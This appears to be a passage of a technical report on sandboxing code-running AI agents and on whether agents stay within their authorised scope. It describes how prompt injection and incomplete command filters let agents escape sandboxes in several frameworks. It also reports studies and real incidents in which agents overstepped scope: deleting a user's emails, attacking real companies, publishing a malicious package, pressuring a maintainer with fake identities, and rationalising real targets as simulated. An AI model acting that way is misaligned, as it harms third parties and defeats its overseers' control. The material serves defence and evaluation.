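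Language models make mistakes when they add long columns of figures, but they can write a short program that does it correctly. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent code execution tool (Preview)* (2026) lists data processing, calculations and charts as the uses of its Python sandbox. With an interpreter, developers also don't have to build a separate tool for every question. If a customer of the investment assistant asks how a portfolio would have done with half the money in farm shares, the stock agent can write a program to calculate the answer.

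Snowflake keeps database access out of the sandbox. The agent runs queries with separate SQL tools and passes the results to the code, so the code needs no database login. Hostile code can read only the rows the agent has already fetched. Each sandbox also belongs to one conversation, unlike the environment agents shared in Dialogflow CX.

### What a container isolates

A container gives a program its own files, its own list of running processes and its own network connection. Code inside can delete all of those files without harming the host, the machine running the container. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape, though none of the failures described below required such a flaw.

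More often, a developer's own settings let the code reach outside the sandbox. Unit 42's two attacks through the interpreter relied on a shared folder and on network access. Making such a folder read-only prevents changes but not theft. Extra privileges can undo the isolation almost completely. For example, code that can control Docker, the software that runs the containers, can start a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

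These settings usually have an innocent purpose. A shared folder is the easiest way to give an agent a spreadsheet, and network access lets the code download a missing library. A developer can avoid both by copying in the one file the task needs and installing the libraries in advance.

### CrewAI's silent fallback

CrewAI's code interpreter was supposed to run Python in a Docker container. According to CERT/CC's March 2026 disclosure, which also covered the request forgery flaw CVE-2026-2286, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox called SandboxPython when it couldn't reach Docker. SandboxPython relied on a list of forbidden Python modules, but the list left out a standard module that lets Python call compiled C functions directly. Hostile code could use that module to escape onto the host.

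CVE-2026-2275 covers the sandbox escape, and CVE-2026-2287 covers the failure to check that Docker was still running. To exploit them, an attacker had to influence the agent through direct or indirect prompt injection, and the developer had to have given the agent the interpreter or turned on a setting that allowed code execution. CERT/CC's note is less clear about how much Docker protected users. It describes the fallback as happening when Docker is unreachable, but it also lists a sandbox bypass as a possible result on machines that use Docker. CERT/CC may have meant machines where Docker stops while the application is running.

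A third flaw, CVE-2026-2285, was in a tool that loads JSON files. The tool didn't check the path it received, so an attacker who influenced the agent could read other files on the server. A working interpreter container would probably not have helped, because the loader runs alongside the agent, outside that container. CrewAI added path checks to its retrieval tools in version 1.14.0. According to its release notes, CrewAI had already fixed a similar problem in version 1.11.1, in a tool that writes files.

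CrewAI first argued in its defence that its public documentation described the fallback. In the statement CERT/CC published, CrewAI acknowledged that the module was missing from the list, but stressed that Docker was the primary environment and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure it was available. It added that the tool checked for Docker at the start of every execution.

The documentation would have helped a developer who read it and set up an alarm for Docker failures. Without one, it would have been little help if an update or a full disk stopped Docker months later, because the application would have kept answering customers as usual. CrewAI conceded that the fallback was silent and that users might expect isolation throughout. Checking whether Docker is running is also of little use if the tool runs the code whatever the result.

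CrewAI initially planned to add the missing module to the list, improve its warnings and documentation, and consider an option to refuse to run code without Docker. By 20 May it had removed the interpreter entirely, including the Docker version, and it now directs developers to outside sandbox services such as E2B. CrewAI's release notes also record an earlier fix for a sandbox escape, in 1.11.0rc1. But Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting crewai-tools package* (2026) lists every version before 1.14.0a4, the preview that removed the tool, as vulnerable to CVE-2026-2287. A developer who upgraded only as far as 1.11.0rc1 probably still had the fallback.

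### Switching off the safeguard

Testing CrewAI only while Docker is working would not reveal the flaw in its fallback. To find this kind of flaw, testers have to disable the safeguard and check whether the system stops.

The test needs only a harmless program that reports where it is running, for instance by looking for a marker file that exists on the host but not in the container. The tester first runs the program normally to confirm that it can't see the marker, then stops Docker in the isolated copy of the application and repeats the request. The system fails closed if the tool returns an error and no code runs, and fails open if the program runs anyway and finds the marker. The tester should also stop Docker partway through a session, because some applications check for Docker only when they start.

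In a multi-agent system, the tester has to keep watching after the interpreter blocks a program and returns an error. The attacks by Triedman and colleagues showed that an orchestrator tries to work around a failed step, so it may hand the same program to another agent with a terminal, which could run it despite the interpreter's block.

Testers can apply the same test to other safeguards by making the content filter time out, disconnecting the program that issues permissions, or leaving an approval request unanswered. Failing closed means customers lose a feature whenever Docker is down, but for a tool that runs arbitrary code, an interruption is nearly always better than running the code unprotected.

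### Why lists of forbidden code fail

CrewAI's fallback sandbox failed because its list of forbidden modules was incomplete. Several other agent tools had the same weakness in 2026.

Microsoft (2026) found a code execution vulnerability in Semantic Kernel, the agent library that it has since combined with AutoGen. Its researchers demonstrated the problem with a hotel finder. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city to a search tool, which inserted it into a short piece of Python and ran the code to filter the records. The mistake is the same as in SQL injection, except that the attacker's text runs as a program instead of a database command. A single prompt could start a program on the host even though the agent had no code interpreter, so removing the interpreter doesn't guarantee that an agent can't run code.

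Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger, so their software scanned each filter for forbidden names and ran it without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past both measures because the list of names was incomplete and Python offers other routes to the same functions. The repaired version, 1.39.4, relies mainly on a list of what is allowed. It accepts comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few approved functions, and rejects nearly everything else. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, has the maximum severity score of 10 in MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026).

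ag2, the fork that shares AutoGen's ancestry, had a weak filter in a tool that passes commands to the operating system's shell. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), the filter missed some characters that separate commands, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and affects versions from 0.13.2 until the fix in 1.1.1. When it became public on 5 November 2026, OffSeq had no record of anyone exploiting it. OffSeq also lists a second affected package from the same project, called autogen, with no fixed version. Some of its users may think they have Microsoft's framework, given the confusion over the AutoGen name. ModelScope's MS-Agent framework had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-2256. The CERT Coordination Center reports that attackers could get past MS-Agent's list of forbidden commands through content that the agent read.

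*GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI, examined how eleven popular open-source agents control shell commands. Adversa AI found that ten of them left a gap, and some of those ten had no filter at all. Most of the eleven are coding assistants that run on a developer's own computer, not multi-agent frameworks.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the command as text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Defeated; opencode missed 16 of 16 test cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
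| Filter that first splits the command into its parts | Cline, Roo-Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 and Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
| No filter, but a person approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Held until the user switched to running on the host |
| Filter that works out much of what the command will do | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

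Five of the six agents with filters let some dangerous commands through. The simplest filters fail because they check a command's text before the shell rewrites it. The shell removes quotation marks, expands abbreviations and can replace part of a command with the output of another, so a command can pass the filter and then become dangerous. Making the list of blocked commands longer doesn't solve this. Such lists also miss ordinary programs that delete or overwrite files only when given certain options.

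The figures in the table count prepared test cases that passed a filter, so they aren't attack success rates. A complete attack also requires the model to write the harmful command. In Adversa AI's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked directly, but it treated the same action as routine work when it appeared among a project's build steps or in a tool's documentation. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* notes that the user must also have turned on automatic approval or turned off the sandbox. Such settings are not that unusual, because automated build systems have nobody present to approve commands. In Aider, a malicious project could include a settings file that turned on automatic testing for the user.

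In its normal mode, Continue blocked or asked permission for all 24 commands in the live test. It also asks about many harmless commands, often several times a session, which is why people turn these protections off. With automatic approval turned on in the command-line version, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and Continue blocked only the six on its list of absolute prohibitions.

### Going around a working sandbox

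Another Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in code on the host, not in the sandbox. The agent ran Python in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, and a helper function on the host copied files out of it. In the .NET version of the library, a developer had accidentally labelled this function as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

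An attacker could use prompt injection to have the agent write a harmful program inside the sandbox and then copy it to a folder on the host whose contents run when the user next signs in. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.71.0 by removing the function that copies files out of the sandbox from the model's tools. It also added a location check for developers who call the function from their own code. In both the Python and .NET versions, a related function that copied files into the sandbox could expose the host's private files.

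In June 2026, Microsoft reported a different way around, which it named AutoJack. It affected AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface in which developers build and try out AutoGen agents. AutoGen Studio runs a small service on the developer's machine that can start MCP servers, and three weaknesses let a web page take control of it:

- The service accepted connections only from pages on the same machine. This keeps out a hostile page in a person's browser, but a browsing agent on that machine counted as local, and so did the page it opened.
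- The login check skipped the MCP service, on the assumption that the service would do its own check. It never did, so turning on logins made no difference.
- The service started whatever program the request named, without comparing it to a list of approved ones.

In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent that summarised web pages opened a malicious page. A script on the page contacted the local service, which started a calculator program under the developer's account. The script ran as soon as the page loaded, so the attack didn't depend on how the model responded to the page's content. A prompt injection could steer an agent to such a page, or a user could unknowingly ask for a summary of it.

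AutoGen's maintainers changed the code so that the service no longer takes the program from the connection request and MCP requests go through the normal login check. It is less clear who had been exposed. Microsoft says the affected service was never part of a release on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. To confirm this, it downloaded version 0.4.2.2 and found no trace of the service in any of the 55 Python files.

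The Hacker News found the vulnerable service, with no login check, in two other builds on PyPI, the pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Neither had been withdrawn. The download statistics on pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* page confirm that 0.4.3.dev2 exists and date it to 23 July 2025, but they do not cover its contents. Microsoft's article is also inconsistent, since it describes the missing login check as a feature of "the version on PyPI".

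Microsoft's statement therefore seems right for the stable release but wrong for PyPI as a whole. An ordinary installation gets the stable version, so only someone who asked for a pre-release would have the flaw. Neither pre-release is among pepy.tech's eight most downloaded versions for a recent quarter, the eighth of which had about 1,700 downloads. When The Hacker News reported on the flaw, PyPI had no fixed build for pre-release users, who had to install from the updated source code.

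### Flaws that need a fooled model and flaws that don't

Training models to resist injection can reduce some of these risks, but AutoJack shows that others don't depend on the model's judgement. Two agent platforms had flaws in 2026 that involved that judgement even less.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* that anyone could register on Paperclip, a platform for running companies with agents, and approve their own request for wider access. They could then import an agent configured to run a command of their choice on the server. Another Paperclip flaw let a hostile web page reach the platform through a developer's ordinary browser, because the local version treated every request from the same machine as coming from an administrator. AutoGen Studio had relied on a similar assumption.

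Ruflo, which coordinates groups of coding agents, let attackers run code without logging in. According to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026), they could also alter the agents' stored memory. Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours of the disclosure, but the fix doesn't remove false memories that attackers have already planted. Owners also need to check the memory, replace their credentials and rebuild the containers.

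| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Must the model be fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI interpreter | Influence over the agent while Docker is unavailable | Yes |
| CrewAI file loader | Influence over the path the agent requests | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel search filter | Influence over a search term | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel file transfer | Influence over two tool calls | Yes |
| ag2 command filter | Influence over a shell command | Probably |
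| AutoJack | A local agent that opens the attacker's page | No |
| Paperclip | An account, or a developer who visits a web page | No |
| Ruflo | A network connection to the platform | No |

Hostile prompts alone would reveal, at best, the flaws in the upper part of the table. The others require an ordinary security test of the software around the agent, in which the tester sends requests directly to each service without a model. For the upper group, the tester can also send the harmful tool call directly, as with the permission matrix. This shows what would happen if a model were fooled, and the result stays valid when the developer changes models.

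A resistant model makes the upper group harder to exploit, but Microsoft still advises developers to treat every value that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Upgrading Semantic Kernel doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand, so Microsoft also recommends searching the logs from the vulnerable period for unexpected programs that the agent's process started.

### Filters, containers and separate machines

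A filter is meant to block harmful commands before they run. It takes little compute, adds little delay and can record exactly what it rejected. But filtering requires predicting what a command will do, which is very difficult for a shell or a language as flexible as Python. When the task is narrow, as with Semantic Kernel's searches, a list of permitted operations is much safer than a list of forbidden ones. A permitted list doesn't suit an interpreter meant to run arbitrary programs.

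A container can limit the damage from a command without anyone having to predict what the command will do. In Adversa AI's test, SWE-agent ran a command that would have wiped a computer, but the command destroyed only the container and left a marker file on the host unchanged.

Adversa AI nevertheless considers a filter like Continue's the only sound choice for developers who run agents on their own computers. It argues that a container can't protect a project or keys that the agent needs inside it, and that people turn off containers that get in the way. The point about convenience is fair, but it applies equally to Continue, which let most of the test commands through once automatic approval was on. Adversa AI also acknowledges that some kinds of harmful command still get past Continue's filter. A developer can give the container a copy of the project, review the changes before accepting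 them, and usually keep the keys outside. Adversa AI's own strongest stopgap also keeps credentials away from the agent, by running it with a substitute home folder that contains none.

A separate physical or virtual machine has its own kernel and runs none of the developer's local services. It would have stopped AutoJack if the browsing agent had run on one machine and AutoGen Studio on another, with no open connection between them. E2B, one of the services that CrewAI now recommends, by default creates a new sandbox for each tool call and closes it afterwards, so nothing that hostile code leaves behind can affect the next call. A developer can keep a sandbox open when an agent needs its earlier results, but this removes that protection. Outside services also cost money, add delay and receive whatever data the code works on.

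Semantic Kernel's sandbox ran on a different machine from the host, but the file transfer flaw still gave an attacker a way back, so a separate machine alone isn't enough. The software that moves files between the two should use only fixed folders on the host, and the model should not be able to choose where a file goes. The sandbox also needs its own outbound network rule, because a remote machine with an open internet connection can leak a customer's portfolio as easily as a local one.

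The most reliable setup for an agent that runs arbitrary code is a disposable container or virtual machine that has no credentials and only the network access the task needs, with the agent refusing to run code when the sandbox is unavailable. A filter is worth adding for its logs and to catch crude attempts early, but the design should still be safe when the filter misses something. Sandbox output also needs careful handling, because hostile code can print text, and if the agent reads that text as an instruction, the attack can continue through the agent's other tools.

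## Whether agents stay in scope when nobody attacks them

An agent can misuse its tools, credentials or sandbox without any attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user named Emily who asks an agent which emails in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes some suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. Emily had asked only for advice, so the agent exceeded its scope by making the decision for her. A test that looked only for harm would miss this, because she loses nothing important.

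Scope adherence is the share of runs in which an agent takes no action outside its scope. It differs from staying on topic, which *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) measured by asking specialised assistants unrelated questions. An appointment assistant that answers a maths question has gone off topic, but it hasn't opened or changed anything it shouldn't.

It is hard to measure whether an agent stays in scope, because an agent that doesn't finish a task may have respected a restriction, misunderstood it, or tried to break it and failed. One solution is to design tasks that an agent can finish only by leaving its scope.

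### Tasks with no permitted solution

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 web security tasks, each asking the agent to retrieve a secret that lies behind a boundary the scope forbids it to cross. In one task, the agent logs in to a fictional company's helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and checks a report that the account can read a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket but may not change who owns it. Opening it directly fails, but an internal function lets the analyst take ownership of the ticket and read the secret. With no restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the function and succeeded. In some runs with a stated scope, agents found the function and stopped.

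Eight models attempted every task three times without restrictions, three times with an informally worded scope and three times with a formal one, for a total of 2,160 runs. The 720 unrestricted runs measure capability. In the other 1,440, submitting the secret proves a violation, because there was no permitted way to get it.

An agent can go out of scope without submitting the secret, so a model judge read the tool calls from runs where the secret wasn't submitted and looked for out-of-scope actions. The judge counted a forbidden request even if it returned an error, but not if the agent only considered making it. The judge wasn't told which model it was grading.

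Agents submitted the secret in 227 violations, and the judge found 331 more. In 46 of those 331 runs, the secret appeared in a tool result but the agent never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw an agent recognise that it had gone out of scope, withhold the secret and look for a permitted solution until it ran out of turns. In the other 285 runs, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the secret. A program that searched the logs for the secret would therefore have caught 273 of the 558 violations, slightly under half.

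| Model | Tasks completed, no restrictions | Proven violations (of 180 runs) | Further runs flagged by judge | Adherence | Adherence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 17 | 37 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 58 | 60 | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42 | 61 | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 34 | 47 | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 24 | 39 | 65.0% | 71.8% |
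| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 36 | 35 | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 8 | 16 | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 8 | 36 | 75.6% | 83.5% |

Overall, violation rates under the formal and informal scope wordings were within half a percentage point of each other. Opus 4.8 violated the informal scope 11 percentage points more often, but 30 tasks are too few to tell whether that would happen again.

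### How the adherence score works

Opus 4.8 submitted the secret in 17 of its 180 runs with a stated scope, so 9.4% were proven violations. The judge flagged 37 of the remaining 163 runs, or 22.7%. If m is the proven share and q is the share of the rest that the judge flagged:

violation rate = m + (1 − m) × q = 0.094 + 0.906 × 0.227 = 0.300

Adherence is 1 − 0.300, or 70.0%.

This calculation assumes that the judge was always right. To check this, a security expert examined 100 runs in which the agent had not submitted the secret, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged half of them. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the 50 flagged runs and found none in the other 50. If those shares hold for all the runs the judge reviewed, about 93 of its 331 flags were false alarms, and all 882 runs it cleared were clean. Its specificity, the share of clean runs it cleared, would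 then be 882 / (882 + 93), or 90.5%, and its sensitivity, the share of real violations it caught, would be 100%.

The flagged share q includes real violations and false alarms. If v is the true share of violations, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity:

q = Se × v + (1 − Sp) × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives:

v = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / (1 + 0.905 − 1) = 0.146

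Replacing q with v gives a violation rate of 0.094 + 0.906 × 0.146 = 0.226 and raises adherence to 77.4%. About 24 of the 37 flagged runs were probably real violations.

The correction applies the same error rates to every model. The judge flagged 9.3% of Trinity's unproven runs, slightly less than the 9.5% of clean runs it is assumed to flag by mistake, so the correction treats all 16 flags as mistakes, though some may well have been real. For most comparisons, sampling error matters more than judge error. Because there are only 30 tasks, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected scores are wide, running from 57.2% to 81.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 21.7% to 47.8% for Sonnet 4.6. The gap between those two models is clear, but many of the smaller gaps in the table are not.

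Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of tasks with no restrictions and 9.4% with a stated scope, the largest drop of any model. However, it had already gone out of scope in many of the runs it didn't complete, so without the judge it would have looked far more restrained than it was.

### When a permitted route exists

Agents can't complete ScopeBench tasks without exceeding their scope, but most real tasks have a legitimate solution. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks designed with both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a user asks the agent to email the marketing team a summary of a quarterly financial report. One model reads the report and sends the summary. Another also sends the requested summary, but it notices a reference to an upcoming board meeting, opens the board's confidential minutes and adds next quarter's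 budget plans to the email.

Cao and colleagues call the second outcome authorisation drift. It includes reading data the task doesn't need, using tools that aren't permitted, widening the task, and continuing after the work should have ended. A program detects it by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of unauthorised calls prepared for each task. Reading too much data was the most common kind in nearly every model and tended to happen early in a run, while the others came later. Limiting how much data an agent may read would therefore address a different problem from checking whether it has finished.

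Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of runs, and Qwen3.6 35B had the highest rate, at 61%. Drifting was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without it on 555 of the 644 tasks analysed (86%). Models completed another 35 tasks only by drifting and never completed the remaining 54.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use, because they chose tasks that tempt agents to drift. Their automatic quality check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, and tasks that kept failing the check went to human reviewers. Qwen3.6 35B produced half of the trial runs, so the selection may partly explain why it had the highest drift rate. In an audit of 20 finished tasks, a human reviewer judged the permitted route workable in only 14.

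Some of the drift may not have been disobedience, because the requests contain no explicit prohibitions and agents have to infer what is in scope from professional norms. For example, one request is for a meeting poll and a follow-up that suits the team's "usual communication style", but it doesn't specify whether the agent may read old messages to learn that style.

Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding a user's instructions into 286 test tasks. Each task has a contract consisting of the request, the criteria for completing it and the specific actions that would exceed the request. The test environment doesn't block those actions, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop and supplies its tools).

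Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, reasoning effort and harness. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). The true rate may be higher, because the test counts only the actions listed in each contract.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks, with a malicious injection in one task of each pair and only ordinary pressures in the other. Agents overstepped their scope in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with only ordinary pressures. Agents may resist injections better because model developers train against them. The injections weren't adaptive, so a determined attacker could make agents overstep more often than ordinary pressures do.

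Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. This is only an association, since the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also answered promptly and turned down every out-of-scope proposal, which a busy person might not do. Still, developers can easily let agents ask questions, and some models rarely asked any. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%.

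### Does capability make it worse?

Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models drift more. They found a correlation of 0.86 between task success and drift across their 13 models. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that capability and adherence do not consistently rise and fall together.

The data conflict less than the conclusions do. ScopeBench's scores also show a correlation of about 0.69 between capability and violations. But most of that correlation comes from Trinity and Nemotron, which completed only 12% of tasks when no restrictions applied and so had fewer chances to reach forbidden data. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.16. Opus 4.8 was the most capable model, yet it stayed in scope about twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

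Weak models can have low drift rates. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in just 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 27% of them. Six models completed between 90% and 93% of runs, and their drift rates ranged from 43% to 61%. The largest of the five Qwen models drifted less than the smallest. When Cao and colleagues compared individual runs and adjusted for model family and subject area, they did not detect a higher drift rate in successful runs than in failed ones.

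Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping. This is weak evidence, because three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, which left little difference in capability to compare.

Once models are good enough to do the task, their capability is a much weaker predictor of whether they will stay in scope, so a company choosing a model has to measure that separately.

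### What changes when the scope is explicit

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests left part of the scope unstated. One asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets but didn't mention ownership, although the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files. With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24.

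The researchers then added a sentence to each request that named the environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and ran everything again. None of the three agents made or proposed an out-of-scope change in any of the 384 runs.

The original figures mostly measure how well agents guess unstated rules, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions they proposed broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. An employee given the same request might have made the same mistakes. The zeros are more informative, though they cover only four kinds of task and eight scope statements. Yang and colleagues took those statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, unlike many instructions from hurried users.

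Stating the scope explicitly also helped the automatic checkers in these products, which are separate models that approve or block an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The researchers resubmitted the recorded out-of-scope actions with and without scope statements.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope statement | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope statement |
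|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Some of the remaining errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that can't see earlier tool results can't tell who owns it. Others were errors of judgement. In one test, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It usually explained that the action was small or reversible. A developer who wants a scope limit to be binding has to prevent the checker from approving out-of-scope actions because it considers the risk acceptable.

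### Why agents obeyed one scope and broke another

Agents respected every scope statement in the coding study, but ScopeBench's models broke theirs in 13% to 66% of runs. The most likely explanation is that obeying helped the coding agents complete their task but kept ScopeBench's agents from completing theirs. A coding agent that is told whose files to delete has a clearer idea of the job. With scope statements, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. In ScopeBench, the agent already has a clear goal, and the scope rules out the only way to reach it.

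| Study | Was the limit stated? | Was there a permitted route? | Software tested | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues | Yes | No | One unnamed harness | 13–66% of runs, by model |
| Cao and colleagues | No, agents had to infer it | On most tasks | Plain tool calling (also ReAct and a LangChain planner) | 3–61% of runs, by model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conveyed by the request | Yes | OpenHands, OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | 11–27% of runs, by configuration |
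| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Only in part | Yes | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 10–42% of tasks, by product |
| Yang and colleagues, scope added | Yes | Yes | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 0% |

The coding study's second round was the only one to combine a stated limit with a clearly available route, and the only one with a clean result. Caldwell and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what agents would do if a permitted route existed. That bound is reasonable for the same tasks with the same stated limit, but it doesn't extend to unstated limits, which some models in the drift study crossed as often as stated ones.

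The studies also differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. The coding agents ran on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, and their scope statements mostly identified objects, while ScopeBench's scope statements prohibited methods. ScopeBench's tasks resemble hacking competitions, and an agent may behave differently if it treats a task as a game. Researchers could isolate the effect of pressure by adding a permitted route to each ScopeBench task and changing nothing else. Caldwell and colleagues plan to add tasks that have both a permitted and a prohibited route.

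### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In 2026, some agents went out of scope on the real internet while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35.

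In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

Only the prompt defined the agents' scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the prompt named the networks in and out of scope but did not say how agents could use the public internet. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

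A configuration error made the problem worse. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt in several runs marked the intended entry point as out of scope. AISI says agents in those runs believed no permitted solution existed, so AISI had accidentally created the same kind of dead end as ScopeBench. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

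AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. By then, one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate. Later agents had found and reused accounts it left behind, so runs that AISI had set up as separate tests had affected one another.

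AISI is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

### Anthropic's tests

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In Anthropic's tests, a misconfiguration allowed it, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a longer assessment.

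The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. Each agent had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts incorrectly described the agents as having no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. The developers relied on network restrictions to keep the agents in scope, but an outside partner had built the environment with the network open.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that anything it could reach was in scope, and attacked it. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. This fits the coding study, in which agents stopped making out-of-scope changes once they knew the limits.

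Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain by a lack of information. It published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

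In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now also attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts at concealment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

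Anthropic had also tried training Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the final version, partly because employees found the alternative more usable, and now considers that a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This suggests that training can make models less inclined to justify exceeding a limit, although the scale doesn't measure scope adherence.

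The investigation also found that one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the prompts, tool calls and results. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Graders should therefore use the tool calls to decide whether an agent stayed in scope before they see its explanation.

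### What carries over to AutoGen and CrewAI

None of these studies used AutoGen or CrewAI, and none measured scope adherence in a team of agents. The exact rates won't transfer, because the software around a model changes its behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs on OpenAI's software, 14.0% on OpenHands and 18.9% on Anthropic's.

Cao and colleagues' LangChain planner most closely resembles an orchestrated team because it separates planning from execution. It reduced Qwen3.6 35B's drift from 61% to 8% of runs. But among runs that didn't drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent safety came from agents doing less. With Llama 3.1 8B, drift rose from 12% to 21%. These results give no reason to expect that a CrewAI manager or AutoGen's Magentic-One would keep agents in scope.

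Stating the scope probably helps in multi-agent frameworks too, provided the statement reaches the agent that acts. If a user tells a CrewAI team to delete only the user's own files and the manager passes on "delete the old files", the coworker gets the same kind of incomplete request that led to mistakes in the coding study. This is less likely in AutoGen, because its agents see more of the conversation. In either framework, a developer can put lasting limits in each specialist agent's instructions.

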